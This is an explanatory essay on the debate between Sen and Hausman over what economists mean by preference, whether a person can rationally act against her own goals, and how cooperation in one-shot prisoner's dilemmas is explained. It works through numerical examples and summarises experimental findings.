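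Suppose Nora would give up 2,000 dollars to be certain of getting one prisoner released, and a chance of release matters to her in proportion to its probability *p*. The weekend is worth 500 dollars to her, which is also what the donation costs. She then prefers donating if *p* × 2,000 > 500, or if *p* is above 25 percent. If she reads that the group succeeds in only 20 percent of cases, donating is worth 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 dollars to her, and an economist can predict that she will go to the sea. The 2,000 dollars measure how much the release matters to her compared with other things she could do with her money. They don't measure a benefit to Nora herself, because the release would not make her own life any better.

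Decancq objects that somebody still has to explain where the distal preferences come from. Economists have traditionally left that to psychologists. Hausman thinks economists could say more, although he does not expect anyone will ever have a general theory of how people form preferences.

### Is the quarrel only verbal?

Much of it is, since both ways of speaking describe the same facts about Nora. Lehtinen also doubts that Sen and Hausman differ much, except on whether a person can choose against her preference. He points out that Hausman separates welfare, choice and desire from preference as carefully as Sen does, and that Sen never explicitly endorsed a theory that gives each person several utility functions.

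But people may not have anything like a total ranking before they choose. Perhaps Nora has never weighed torture against a holiday, and decides on the spot when she sees the donation page. A slightly different page might have led her to decide the other way. Some psychologists and economists hold that people often construct their preferences this way. Hausman says that such theories are an attempt to explain how preferences arise, but that they also "destabilize" the standard explanation of choice. If the ranking changes with every page Nora looks at, an economist can't learn it on one occasion and use it to predict what she does on another.

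Sen's separate rankings might be steadier here than a total ranking. Nora's views on how much she would enjoy the sea and whether torture is wrong could be steady even if the way she combines them is not. In that case, an economist would learn more from her partial rankings than from the total one. For a familiar choice, such as between two brands of coffee, the total ranking is probably steady enough and much simpler to use. Lehtinen worries that one often can't tell in advance whether a situation is close enough to a typical problem in economics for total rankings to work.

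### Do economists need a definition?

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Angner claims that economists need no explicit definition of preference. A geometry textbook can state axioms about points and lines without first defining a point. Similarly, economists could let their axioms, and the way they use them, settle what "preference" means.

Angner also doubts that people form total rankings. As Hausman reports the argument, forming a complete and transitive ranking would require weighing a huge number of considerations against each other, and cognitive science gives good reason to think people don't do this. Economists' own models of how preferences form and change don't include such weighing either.

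Hausman replies that he agrees, and that economists have no such process to describe, because complete and transitive rankings are only an idealization. He takes some of the blame for the misunderstanding, since parts of his book do suggest that economists are committed to an account of exhaustive weighing. On his definition, someone could have a total ranking just by having extraordinarily reliable intuitions.

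Angner also objects that the economists who shaped the discipline after the Second World War treated preferences as a starting point and refused to connect them with anything mental. Hausman grants that this is true of important figures such as Samuelson, but says that they misunderstood their own practice. This makes his appeal to practice harder to assess, because he can't simply report what economists mean by "preference" when some of them explicitly meant something else. He has to show that their models require preferences to be more than choices, and cases like Tony's do show that.

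That still leaves the question of whether a definition is useful. The first two axioms are true of many relations that have nothing to do with preference, such as "at least as old as" among people. Adding choice determination excludes the age relation, but in a population of egoists the axioms would fit both a ranking by expected advantage and a total ranking. An economist who only wants to predict how many apples people will buy doesn't need to know which of the two he has. He does need to know if he also claims that people are better off for having bought them, because that follows from a ranking by expected advantage but not from a total ranking. So Angner's position is plausible for prediction but much less so for judgments about welfare. Angner ends up closer to Hausman than one would expect, describing Hausman's account as a "useful model of the theory".

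### Can a committee have preferences?

Guala objects to treating preferences as mental states. He thinks they are dispositions that depend on beliefs, a description he takes from Hausman's own book. A thing has a disposition to do *B* in circumstances *C* if its causal properties make it do *B* when *C* occurs. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and people knew this long before they knew anything about ions.

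The same disposition can have different causes, even in one person. Suppose Tony got sick from a pepperoni pizza and has turned pepperoni down three times since. The first time, the thought of it made him feel sick. The second time, he felt fine but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala says that Tony had the same preference on all three occasions. This helps Hausman against Angner, because it shows how an economist can attribute a preference to someone without saying what caused it.

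For a committee, the causes may not be psychological at all. Suppose three professors have to hire one of three candidates, and rank them as follows:

- First professor: Smith, Jones, Brown
- Second professor: Brown, Smith, Jones
- Third professor: Jones, Brown, Smith

University rules require the committee to compare the candidates two at a time and decide by majority. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith. The committee's preferences are circular, like the car buyer's. Hers were circular because she was saving effort, and might not be if she thought harder. But each professor already has a transitive ranking, so more thought would not remove the circle unless one of them changed his mind. Otherwise, the university has to change its rules.

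Guala adds that biologists find systematic preferences in animals. Hermit crabs given electric shocks, for example, are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. He doubts that a single psychological theory will cover people, crabs, robots and committees, and suggests "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

Hausman's account is somewhat less general because he limits it to people, but this doesn't affect his dispute with Sen, which was always about human motives. He used "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choices, so his view was already close to Guala's.

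Guala also thinks the main effect of what Sen calls commitments is to make people less sensitive to costs and benefits, as when an honest official refuses a bribe and keeps refusing when the briber raises it. He says such behaviour falls outside choice theory only if no change in costs or benefits would affect it. But a total ranking can describe even an official who would refuse any bribe. If refusing gets the number 1 and taking a bribe of *b* dollars gets *b*/(*b* + 1), larger bribes get higher numbers but none reaches 1. The official's ranking is then complete and transitive, with refusing at the top.

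### Preference as what a person would choose

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) relies on people's beliefs about their options. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" and thinks economists can still define preference by choice. On her definition, "someone prefers *a* to *b*" means only that they do or would choose *a* over *b* from some specified set of options.

Hausman asks whether defining preference by choice refers to actual or hypothetical choices. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means actually choosing it when those are the only two options, he does not prefer it. If it means never choosing bran flakes when toast is available, he does prefer toast, because the choice has never come up. But by the same reasoning he also prefers bran flakes to toast, so actual choices can't define preference.

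Thoma seems to have hypothetical choices in mind as well. But Hausman says that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction of what the person would choose. To make that prediction, an economist has to attribute to the person a present disposition to take the toast if he came to believe that he could have either. Hausman says that a disposition to choose is a preference in the mental sense when it depends on a belief.

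This doesn't quite follow, because Thoma already lets beliefs into her account, and she can agree that he has the disposition without agreeing that an evaluation lies behind it. In the breakfast case, it makes little difference who is right, since both would expect him to take the toast. The difference matters when a person cares about something she could not choose, and there Hausman has the stronger argument. Darcy's preference for being accepted explains why he proposes, even if no choice, real or imagined, would express that preference.

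Revealed preference theory also has to answer the old charge of circularity, that it explains choices by citing those same choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this charge rests on a mistaken view of explanation. On a unificationist view, a theory explains by bringing many different facts under a few patterns. Saying that a man prefers tea explains little about why he bought it this morning, but a single ranking that fits hundreds of his purchases at different prices explains quite a lot. This seems to answer the circularity charge well, but it doesn't solve the problem about beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory still has considerable power among economists after so much criticism.

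Thoma gives two practical reasons for preferring her definition. It lets economists ignore the psychology behind people's preferences, and it lets them predict future choices directly from past ones. Hausman replies that total rankings already leave out most of the psychology, and that predicting directly from past choices often fails. How someone voted between candidates P and Q helps to predict her vote between R and S only if we can learn from it something about which policies and personalities she likes. Similarly, suppose an economist knows that Nora gave 500 dollars to help prisoners, and wants to know whether she will give to the victims of a flood. She probably will if she gives whenever she thinks her money will relieve a lot of suffering, but she may not if she gave because she can't stand governments that torture people.

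## Can a person rationally act against her own goals?

Nora acted against her own advantage when she gave away the price of a weekend by the sea, but she did it for something she wanted, to stop the torture. Sen and Hausman agree that people act against their own advantage and that doing so can be perfectly rational. In the garden example, Nora wants the sunny corner for a plum tree and doesn't care whether Omar gets his bench, but she leaves the corner to him anyway. Sen makes the much stronger claim that she can do this rationally without having acquired a new goal.

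Whether Sen's claim contradicts Hausman depends on what counts as a goal. Hausman assumes that Nora never knowingly picks one option when she prefers another, so leaving the corner must come above planting the tree in her total ranking. If her goals are just whatever she ranks first overall, then by definition she can't knowingly act against them. But a total ranking can reflect things other than goals. Hausman could say that Nora's goals favour the tree, but that her regard for Omar's plans outweighs them. His concept of preference doesn't settle whether she was pursuing a goal of her own. The main objection to Sen's claim comes from the theory of action, and Philip Pettit made it in the same 2005 symposium.

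### Making room for other people's goals

Sen credits the economist Gary Becker and others with broadening what economists count as self-interest, but in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* he complains that they still treat rationality as the pursuit of it. He would still object if they counted other people's welfare among the things a person wants. He thinks that living in a society gives people reasons to consider each other's goals, and that a rational person can act on those reasons even when doing so conflicts with her own goals.

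In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen distinguishes two ways a commitment can affect a person. It can change what she wants. It can also change what she chooses, because she recognizes other people's goals "beyond the extent to which other people's goals get incorporated within one's own goals" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2006, *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*).

Suppose the tree is worth 300 dollars to Nora, and she is fond enough of Omar that she would pay 50 dollars for him to have his bench. To that extent, his goal has become one of hers. Her own goals still favour the tree by 300 − 50 = 250 dollars, but she leaves the corner to him. According to Sen, she may do this just because she thinks Omar's plans count too, even where she doesn't share them.

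The rules people follow out of commitment need not be moral. Pauer-Studer points out that Sen's notion of commitment also covers someone who follows the rules of a club. In his 1985 paper, Sen traced such rules to the sense of identity people get from belonging to a community.

Many commitments don't require the strong claim. The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, sorts explanations based on commitment into five kinds and finds that people still pursue their own goals in three of them. Someone may throw away a full pack of cigarettes to keep herself from smoking, act on a principle she has thought about and adopted, or embrace a moral rule as at least partly her own goal. Sen needs the strong claim only for people who put a group's goal in place of their own, or who follow a convention that overrides what they want.

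### Pettit's objection

Pettit distinguishes "goal-modifying" commitments, which change what a person wants, from "goal-displacing" commitments, which lead her to act on something other than her own goals. He has no quarrel with goal-modifying commitments, but he calls goal-displacing ones "highly implausible". His objection, which both Cudd and Pauer-Studer discuss, runs roughly like this:

1. When a person acts intentionally, she has a goal and does what she believes will achieve it.
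2. Somebody else's goal can't guide her action unless she takes it up herself.
3. Nora intentionally leaves the corner alone because Omar has plans for it. So she must have a goal that explains this, such as staying out of his way.
4. So her commitment has given her a new goal, and she is acting on it.

Pettit thinks rejecting line 1 would create a serious problem for Sen. We explain Nora's walk to the shed by saying that she wanted a spade and believed there was one there. Philosophers call this the belief-desire model, and rational choice theory is a more precise version of it. If Nora could act intentionally without pursuing any goal of her own, this familiar kind of explanation would fail for her.

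Cudd restates the problem as a dilemma. If Nora's commitment moves her from outside, she isn't really the one acting, and there is something "robotic, slavish, or simply non-agential" about her. If it moves her from inside, it has become her goal. She doesn't act against her own goals in either case.

This objection depends on the word "goal" in much the same way as the argument for universal self-interest depended on "prefer". Line 1 is hard to deny if a goal is whatever a person is trying to do. In that sense, staying out of Omar's way is one of Nora's goals. But Sen is talking about what she wants to bring about, and someone can try to follow a rule without wanting to bring about any particular result. We can see the difference by comparing Nora with two other neighbours, Ada and Bea, who would also leave the corner to Omar:

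- Ada wants Omar to have his bench.
- Bea wants to get in his way as little as possible over the years.
- Nora follows a rule of not taking a spot that he has plans for.

Let's leave aside Nora's fondness for Omar. Suppose also they both know that if she gives up the corner now, she will lose patience in the spring and take two other spots he wants. If she takes the corner now, she will leave those two alone.

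| | Ada | Bea | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the corner to Omar in the ordinary case | yes | yes | yes |
| Spends an afternoon helping him carry the bench | yes | no | no |
| Takes the corner now to avoid taking two spots later | no | yes | no |

Ada won't take the corner because the bench is supposed to go there. Bea takes it because getting in Omar's way once is better than getting in his way twice. Nora's rule forbids her to take this spot today, even if breaking the rule once would prevent her from breaking it twice.

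Pettit could reply that Nora also has the goal of not taking Omar's corner today. This is consistent, but the goal is so narrow that it only restates her rule. Sen is right that we can't describe Nora by adding Omar's bench, or fewer conflicts with Omar, to the things she wants, and Pettit is also right that she is guided by something she accepts herself.

### Limits on pursuing one's goals

Pauer-Studer thinks that Pettit takes goal displacement too literally. She compares it to an ordinary change of plans. Someone who has struggled for years to publish a book may give up writing and become a musician. Nobody would say that she had lost her identity or stopped acting on her own goals. But Pauer-Studer expects critics to answer that both goals belong to the same person, whereas they objected to taking over other people's goals.

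Pauer-Studer's argument is stronger where she relies on an idea that Sen added in 2002. Besides the three assumptions about self-interest from his 1985 paper, he discussed a person's ability to examine her own goals and reasons. Nora can ask whether it's all right to pursue the tree when Omar has plans for the same spot, and decide that it isn't. Pauer-Studer argues that we can accept such scrutiny as part of rationality without giving up the belief-desire model.

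On this reading, Nora pursues her own goals within limits she has set herself, and she never takes over Omar's goal. Pauer-Studer describes self-goal choice as the assumption that people pursue their goals unrestrained by any other values or norms. Nora violates that assumption, and there is nothing strange about that. This reading makes Sen's claim much less radical than it sounded, but it fits the garden example better than the idea that Omar's goals have replaced Nora's.

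### Goals that belong to a group

Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, accepts part of Pettit's criticism. He says that literally acting on other people's goals would amount to "some paradoxical self-elimination". But the symposium that Peter and Schmid introduced also contains a defence of Sen's claim, on the grounds that the criticism holds only for individual goals and that people also have shared goals, which can't be reduced to individual ones.

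Suppose Nora and Omar both want the garden fence painted, and they start at opposite ends without having agreed on anything. If Omar goes home after an hour, Nora may be disappointed, but he hasn't let her down. If they had been painting the fence *together*, she could complain that he had left her to finish it. In both cases, each of them wants a painted fence and knows the other does too. So a list of what each of them wants seems to leave out something they have only as a pair.

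Nora's part also depends on what she and Omar are doing together. She is painting the left half of the fence because Omar is painting the right half, and she wouldn't want a half-painted fence for its own sake. Sen similarly wrote in a 1986 article that "we" may be the natural unit of first-person decision.

Schmid (2009), in a chapter also called *Beyond self-goal choice*, says that even sympathetic interpreters tend to reject Sen's most radical claim. But he says the claim is true "in the most straightforward sense" once we consider collective goals.

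However, a goal that belongs to Nora and Omar together is still partly Nora's. Cudd sees nothing mysterious in a person acting on a collective goal that she considers at least partly her own. Schmid shows that a person can act on a goal that isn't hers alone, but Sen's argument requires that she can act on something that isn't her goal at all, or refrain from pursuing a goal that is hers.

Schmid's account also fits the garden case poorly, because Nora and Omar have no joint project there and want to use the same spot for different things. One could say they share the goal of getting along, but then Nora's reason for leaving the corner would disappear if Omar were moving out next week and she would never see him again. Sen's point about living in a society seems to apply to Omar even then. Schmid's reply works much better for teams and families than for strangers.

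### Commitments that people don't notice

Cudd tries to escape the dilemma by giving up the idea that agency always consists in pursuing one's own goals. She thinks people also act as agents when they respond to norms they have absorbed and may not be thinking about. She calls these norms "tacit commitments". One of her examples is people in Kansas wearing formal suits in summer, when it is humid and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Some do it on purpose, but others have never asked why they do it.

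Cudd also imagines a student named Anil who picks a mango. If he wants to impress his girlfriend by cooking authentic Indian food for a dormitory fundraiser, he is pursuing his own goal, which Cudd calls "autonomy-agency". If he always cooks the food of his homeland and picks the mango out of habit, a norm of his group guides him even though he has not made it his aim. Cudd calls this "identity-agency". Such a commitment comes from outside, but it now works through Anil's own behaviour, so he is not just a robot or a slave.

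Cudd allows for a real kind of behaviour here, but it covers fewer cases than her examples suggest. She admits that a habit can serve a person's own goals even when he isn't thinking about them. If Anil began cooking Indian food because he liked it, and still likes it, he is not acting on anyone else's goal when he cooks it out of habit.

The larger difficulty is that Sen was talking about *rational* action. In his 2005 paper he says that recognizing other people's goals may be part of rational thought, but Anil isn't thinking about the matter at all. Cudd replies that the person need not have a rational motive at the time, as long as an observer could make sense of the behaviour, or he could do so himself once he became aware of it. But her examples of tacit commitments include racial and ethnic prejudice, and an observer can often explain a prejudice by a community's norms without showing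 that it is rational to act on it.

Tacit commitments also stop being tacit when people notice and endorse them. Cudd says that these people's intentions then explain their behaviour in the ordinary way. If asked why she left the corner alone, Nora can say that Omar had plans for it, and she would stand by that answer. Her commitment therefore isn't tacit, and Cudd's account doesn't help Sen with the case where he needs it most.

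Anil is a harder case for Hausman than for Pettit. Pettit's objection is about intentional action, and he could say that Anil's habit is not fully intentional. For Hausman, the norm raises the same problem as the order of the two groups on Nora's web page. The norm influences Anil's choice, but Anil might laugh if told that it was why he picked the mango.

Cudd concedes that economists cannot use her account to decide when to explain behaviour by a tacit commitment and when by, say, concern for one's reputation. She thinks the loss of predictive power is worth it because economists could describe and evaluate more kinds of behaviour.

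### Putting the rule into the ranking

Nora's rule looks like a constraint, since it keeps her from doing something she wants to do. But a constraint in the economist's sense limits what a person can do, as a budget or a locked gate does. Nora knows that she could plant the tree this afternoon, so Hausman counts her rule among the things that shape her preferences. One could also stretch the word "constraint" to include rules that people impose on themselves. The two descriptions of Nora look like this:

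| | What she can choose | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is part of her preferences | plant or leave | leave ≻ plant |
| The rule is a constraint | leave | plant ≻ leave |

Both descriptions imply that she will leave the corner alone. But if Omar gave up on his bench, she would be delighted and would go and plant her tree. The constraint description gets this right, because removing the rule leaves a ranking with the tree at the top. If the economist knows only that she prefers leaving the corner alone, he might expect her to be sorry.

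Hausman can get it right too, by dividing the options more finely. Nora's total ranking is then:

1. plant the tree when Omar has no plans for the corner
2. leave the corner alone
3. plant the tree when he has plans for it

This ranking is complete and transitive, and it predicts that she will plant the tree once Omar changes his mind. But the economist has to know about the rule before he can divide the options correctly. Hausman would probably agree, because he wants economists to study how people form their preferences as well as what they prefer.

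The economist may also go wrong if he treats the rule as one more thing that Nora weighs. Suppose again that the tree is worth 300 dollars to her and Omar's bench is worth 50. Her choice implies that following the rule is worth more than 250 dollars to her. If the economist puts it at 400, he will predict that she plants the tree once it is worth more than 50 + 400 = 450 dollars. That may well be correct, since most people would probably break a rule about garden corners if enough were at stake. But if she would keep the rule whatever the tree was worth, any finite sum is too low. A total ranking could still describe her, just as it could describe the official who refuses every bribe. The economist's only mistake would be to assume that she would break the rule for a valuable enough tree.

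Treating the rule as a constraint has the opposite weakness, because it implies that Nora will never break the rule while it applies. If she plants the tree when it becomes valuable enough, the economist has to explain how she chose something he had said she couldn't. If he includes the rule in her ranking instead, he can say that the tree now outweighs it.

When the economist makes every rule part of the ranking, he mainly loses information about why one option comes out on top. He needs that information to predict what Nora would do if the reason for a rule disappeared. He could keep it in a separate account of how she forms her preferences, or he could keep her goals and her rules apart from the start, as Sen would.

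### Does a rational person have to maximize anything?

Sen answered a related complaint before Pettit and Hausman wrote their papers. In 2001 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that he had described committed action without offering a conception of rationality under which it makes sense. According to Cudd, Sen replied that Anderson had misunderstood how much a theory of maximizing can cover, and suggested that it could be extended to include people who act on goals other than their own.

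Cudd finds a way to do this in *Rational Fools*, where Sen says that ranking her orderings helps a person compare the preferences she might have, or might act as if she had. If Nora comes to *have* an ordering that puts leaving the corner first, her goals have changed, but if she only acts *as if* she had it, she can maximize that ordering while still wanting the tree.

This would give Hausman nearly everything he asks for. The ordering Nora acts on would be her total ranking, and he does not need to insist that it consists of her goals. Pettit would not be satisfied, because he would want to know what goal she has in acting as if she had other preferences. Anderson could still ask why it is rational for her to do so.

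But Sen had said something quite different in his 1986 article, according to Cudd. There he describes rational choice in terms of the options that a person decides, on reflection, not to choose. If *S* is the set of options, he writes *R*(*S*) for the ones she rejects, and any option outside *R*(*S*) is a rational choice. Suppose that Nora could do one of four things this afternoon:

- plant her tree in the corner
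- dig a pond there
- leave the corner bare
- help Omar with his bench

She rejects the tree and the pond because they would get in his way, so *R*(*S*) contains both. She can rationally leave the corner bare or help with the bench, and she need not have decided which is better. Sen writes that there "might not even be any 'everything considered' maximand", meaning that a person's choices may not maximize anything, even when everything is taken into account. Cudd takes this as support for Anderson, Pettit and Hausman's reading of Sen, on which some committed action can't be explained as maximizing at all.

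An economist might answer that Nora is indifferent between the two remaining options, so her ranking is total. But if she were indifferent, any small advantage should decide the matter. If Omar offered her a biscuit for helping, she would have to prefer helping. It seems quite possible that she would take the biscuit into account and still not know which option she preferred. In that case her ranking has a gap, and she can choose sensibly anyway.

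Sen also denies that maximizing is enough to make someone rational. As Pauer-Studer reports, he calls it "patently stupid" to maximize in pursuit of a crazy goal. Hausman doesn't have to disagree, because he uses total rankings to predict choices and doesn't claim that people's actual rankings are complete or rational. An economist can infer from *R*(*S*) that Nora won't plant the tree or dig the pond this afternoon, but not whether she will help Omar with the bench.

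## How does each view explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma?

A prisoner's dilemma involves two people's decisions, unlike Nora's decision about whether to plant a tree in the garden corner. Each person does better by looking after herself, whatever the other does, but if both look after themselves, both do worse than if neither had. People often cooperate anyway, and Sen and Hausman disagree about how to describe this cooperation.

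Suppose Nora plays the game once, over a computer, with a stranger called Ravi. Each of them has to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. An experimenter then pays them as follows, with Nora's money first:

| | Ravi cooperates | Ravi defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nora cooperates | $4, $4 | $0, $5 |
| Nora defects | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Whatever Ravi does, cooperating costs Nora $1 and brings him $4 more.

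### Money and preferences

This table is a game form, which means that it lists what each player can do and what happens as a result. To turn it into a game, we have to add how each player ranks the four outcomes. Let's write (C, D) for the outcome in which Nora cooperates and Ravi defects. If Nora cares only about her own money, she ranks them like this:

(D, C) ≻ (C, C) ≻ (D, D) ≻ (C, D)

She then prefers to defect if Ravi cooperates, because she gets $5 instead of $4. She also prefers to defect if he defects, because she gets $1 instead of nothing. Game theorists call defecting a dominant strategy for her, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. If Ravi cares only about his own money, it is dominant for him too. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and each leaves with $1 when each could have had $4.

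The numbers in a game are utilities, so they only indicate a ranking, unlike the dollars in a game form. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, points out that changing a player's top number from 4 to 12,468 would leave the game the same. If an experimenter changed the dollars that much, people might well behave differently.

The game is a dilemma because both players prefer (C, C) to (D, D). As in Rubinstein and Salant's matching game, neither player alone can choose between those two outcomes.

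### Two ways to rank the outcomes differently

Suppose Nora understands the payments and cooperates. Hausman concludes that she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Her choice can't affect Ravi's, so if she ranked the outcomes by her own money, she would prefer to defect. On Hausman's view, she never knowingly picks an option when she prefers another, so she must rank the outcomes in some other way. We can infer from her choice only that, for at least one of Ravi's two options, she doesn't prefer to defect.

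She may not want to take advantage of someone who cooperates, but not want anyone to take advantage of her either. Her ranking would then be:

(C, C) ≻ (D, C) ≻ (D, D) ≻ (C, D)

If Ravi feels the same way, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects, so what they do depends on what they expect. Suppose taking advantage of Ravi would bother Nora as much as losing $2, so that (D, C) is worth 5 − 2 = 3 dollars to her. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* to her and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. She prefers to cooperate if 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, that is, if *p* is above 50 percent.

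Alternatively, Nora may want the two of them to take as much money from the experimenter as possible. They get $8 between them if both cooperate, $5 if one does and $2 if neither does, so she ranks the outcomes like this:

(C, C) ≻ (C, D) ∼ (D, C) ≻ (D, D)

Cooperating is now dominant for her, since it adds $3 to the total whatever Ravi does. She would cooperate even if she were sure he would defect.

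Hausman points out in his 2005 paper that pure altruists, like selfish people, can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Nora and Ravi each start with $4, and each has a button that costs the person who presses it $4 and gives the other person $1. Two egoists would leave their buttons alone and keep $4 each. But if Nora and Ravi each care only about how much the other gets, pressing is dominant for both, because it gives the other person another dollar. They each end up with $4 − $4 + $1 = $1, although each would rather the other had $4.

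### Following a rule instead

In Sen's explanation, Nora can cooperate without ranking the outcomes differently. Suppose her only goal is to make money, and she would be happy to go home with $5 and leave Ravi with nothing. Her goals then put her in a prisoner's dilemma. Sen thinks she may cooperate anyway because she follows a rule of reciprocity, such as doing her part whenever she expects the other person to do his. Unlike someone with the assurance ranking, she doesn't think (C, C) is a better result than (D, C).

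Sen also says that people can act *as if* they had other preferences, which is one use he has for ranking a person's possible orderings. Nora could act on the assurance ranking while really ranking the outcomes by her own money. If Ravi does the same, and each expects the other to cooperate, they get $4 each. If they both acted on their real rankings, they would get only $1 each, which is worse by those same rankings.

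This gives them a good reason to want *both* of them to act that way, but it doesn't give Nora a reason to do so on her own, because if Ravi cooperates, she still makes a dollar more by defecting. Whether it is rational for her to turn down the dollar depends on whether a person can rationally act against her own goals.

Both descriptions predict that Nora cooperates if she expects Ravi to. Sen's makes it easier to see why she might find cooperating difficult, because it includes a goal she chooses not to pursue. Hausman can also say that she was tempted, but only when he explains how she came to rank the outcomes.

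### What can economists deduce from a game?

Hausman's main reason for using a single concept of preference comes from game theory. Game theorists try to deduce what people will do from their available choices, knowledge and utilities. Hausman argues that they can do this only if the utilities represent total rankings.

Suppose an economist uses the numbers 5, 4, 1 and 0 to represent only how much Nora wants each sum of money. Nora might act only on those wants and defect, follow the rule of reciprocity and cooperate if she expects Ravi to, or follow a stricter rule and cooperate whatever she expects. The numbers are the same in all three cases, so the economist can't deduce from them what she will do. He could if they represented her total ranking, at least when one strategy is dominant.

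The players have the same problem. If Ravi has the assurance ranking, he wants to cooperate only if Nora will. If he knows only how much she wants the money, he will expect her to defect and will defect himself, even though she was going to cooperate.

Sen could answer that an economist can list Nora's goals and her rule separately and deduce her choice from both. This would work, because Hausman has shown that everything that affects a choice has to be somewhere in the model, but not that all of it has to be part of her preferences. In standard game theory, however, whether a strategy is dominant or two strategies are in equilibrium depends on how the players' utilities compare, so a rule that isn't reflected in the utilities makes no difference. An economist who wants to use these tools should therefore include the rule in Nora's preferences, as Hausman suggests. Even if Nora only acts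 as if she had the assurance ranking, as Sen holds, the payoff table would need that ranking's numbers.

### Where do the rankings come from?

Hausman's approach makes it almost trivial that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. If someone cooperates, the economist concludes that she was playing a different game. Hausman admits that game theory then doesn't explain why players rank the outcomes as they do. He thinks economists also need a theory of how games are constituted, which would explain how people facing a game form come to prefer some of its outcomes to others. His 2012 book gives an example of one game form with two different games, and discusses a prisoner's dilemma with social norms.

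In a very simple theory of this kind, Nora subtracts *n* dollars from anything she gets by defecting against someone who cooperates, because she accepts a norm against doing so. She values every other outcome at the amount of money she gets from it.

| Pay for defecting alone | *n* | Value of defecting alone | Value of both cooperating | Nora's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 4 | prisoner's dilemma |
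| $5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | assurance game |
| $7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | prisoner's dilemma |

If the economist learns from other games that Nora's *n* is about 2, he can predict that she may cooperate when defecting alone pays $5 but will defect when it pays $7. He would be wrong if she cooperated at $7.

To make this prediction, the economist has to separate how much Nora wants the money from how much the norm matters to her, as Sen would.

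### How often do people cooperate?

Experimenters control the game form, but they can't decide what game people are playing. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) are careful to describe their payoffs as only material payoffs, and they make no claim about how these relate to utility more broadly.

In their largest experiment, 1,609 people recruited online each played one game, once, for real money. The experimenters assigned each person at random to one of eight versions and labelled the choices "A" and "B". Everyone had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results. Between 47 and 64 percent cooperated, depending on the version. In the version most like Nora's, 64 percent cooperated. A lone defector in that version got 600 points,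 two cooperators got 500 each, two defectors got 200 each, and a lone cooperator got 20.

Students seem to cooperate less. In another experiment, Gächter and colleagues had students at the University of Nottingham play all eight versions without learning the results until the end. Only 45 percent cooperated in the version most like Nora's. A quarter of the students always defected, 8 percent always cooperated, and the other 67 percent cooperated in some versions and defected in others. So most of the students were neither simply maximizing their own money nor following a rule of always cooperating.

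A larger collection of experiments gives a similar picture. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter and colleagues went back to the 73 games in her data that people had played once or with changing partners, and kept the 36 that met two conditions:

- The payoffs are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma.
- Two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector.

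They used these 36 games to estimate an equation for the average rate of cooperation. It gives a rate of about 39 percent for payments of $5, $4, $1 and $0. This estimate is rough, because the equation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between games.

These results refute the claim that everybody ranks the outcomes by how much money they themselves receive and acts on that ranking. But they don't refute the claim that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, as Hausman understands it, because he would deny that the cooperators were in one.

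### Do cooperators behave like players in an assurance game?

In the large online experiment, people who thought the other player was 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate were about 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves. This fits the assurance ranking and Sen's rule of reciprocity equally well. It doesn't fit people for whom cooperating is dominant, since they would cooperate whatever they expected. But the expectations may not cause the cooperation, because someone who has decided to cooperate may then assume that other people are like her.

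The assurance ranking also implies that people should cooperate less when they have more to lose by cooperating alone. Mengel found that this risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games. But risk had no clear effect when Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 games, or in their own experiments. In two versions that were otherwise identical, cooperation was 61 percent when a lone cooperator earned 90 points and 64 percent when a lone cooperator earned 20.

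The gain from mutual cooperation had a more reliable effect. In the online experiment, an average of 59 percent cooperated in the four versions where two defectors got 200 points each, against 52 percent in the four where they got 400. Defecting made people more money in all eight versions, so the change should not have affected anyone who wanted only money. It should have affected people who always reciprocate only by changing what they expected the other player to do, but the effect remained when the researchers controlled for expectations. Some people seem to weigh the benefits of cooperating, as we would expect on Hausman's account. Sen could reply that a sensible rule also depends on how much is at stake.

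*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) combined 2,340 average levels of cooperation from experiments with 229,528 participants. The experiments included public goods games, in which people decide how much to contribute to something that benefits their whole group. Cooperation increased most when players could reward or punish each other, or could talk. Rewards and punishments can change the payoffs, but talking doesn't change the game form. Hausman could say that a conversation changes how people rank the outcomes, for example because they have made a promise. Sen could say that it gives people who already follow a rule of reciprocity the assurance they need to cooperate.

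*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of game form matters. The researchers asked 50,339 people in 125 countries to choose between $100 and $70, or similar sums in their own currency. If both players took the smaller sum, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. The share who took the smaller sum was 69 percent worldwide and ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to over 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

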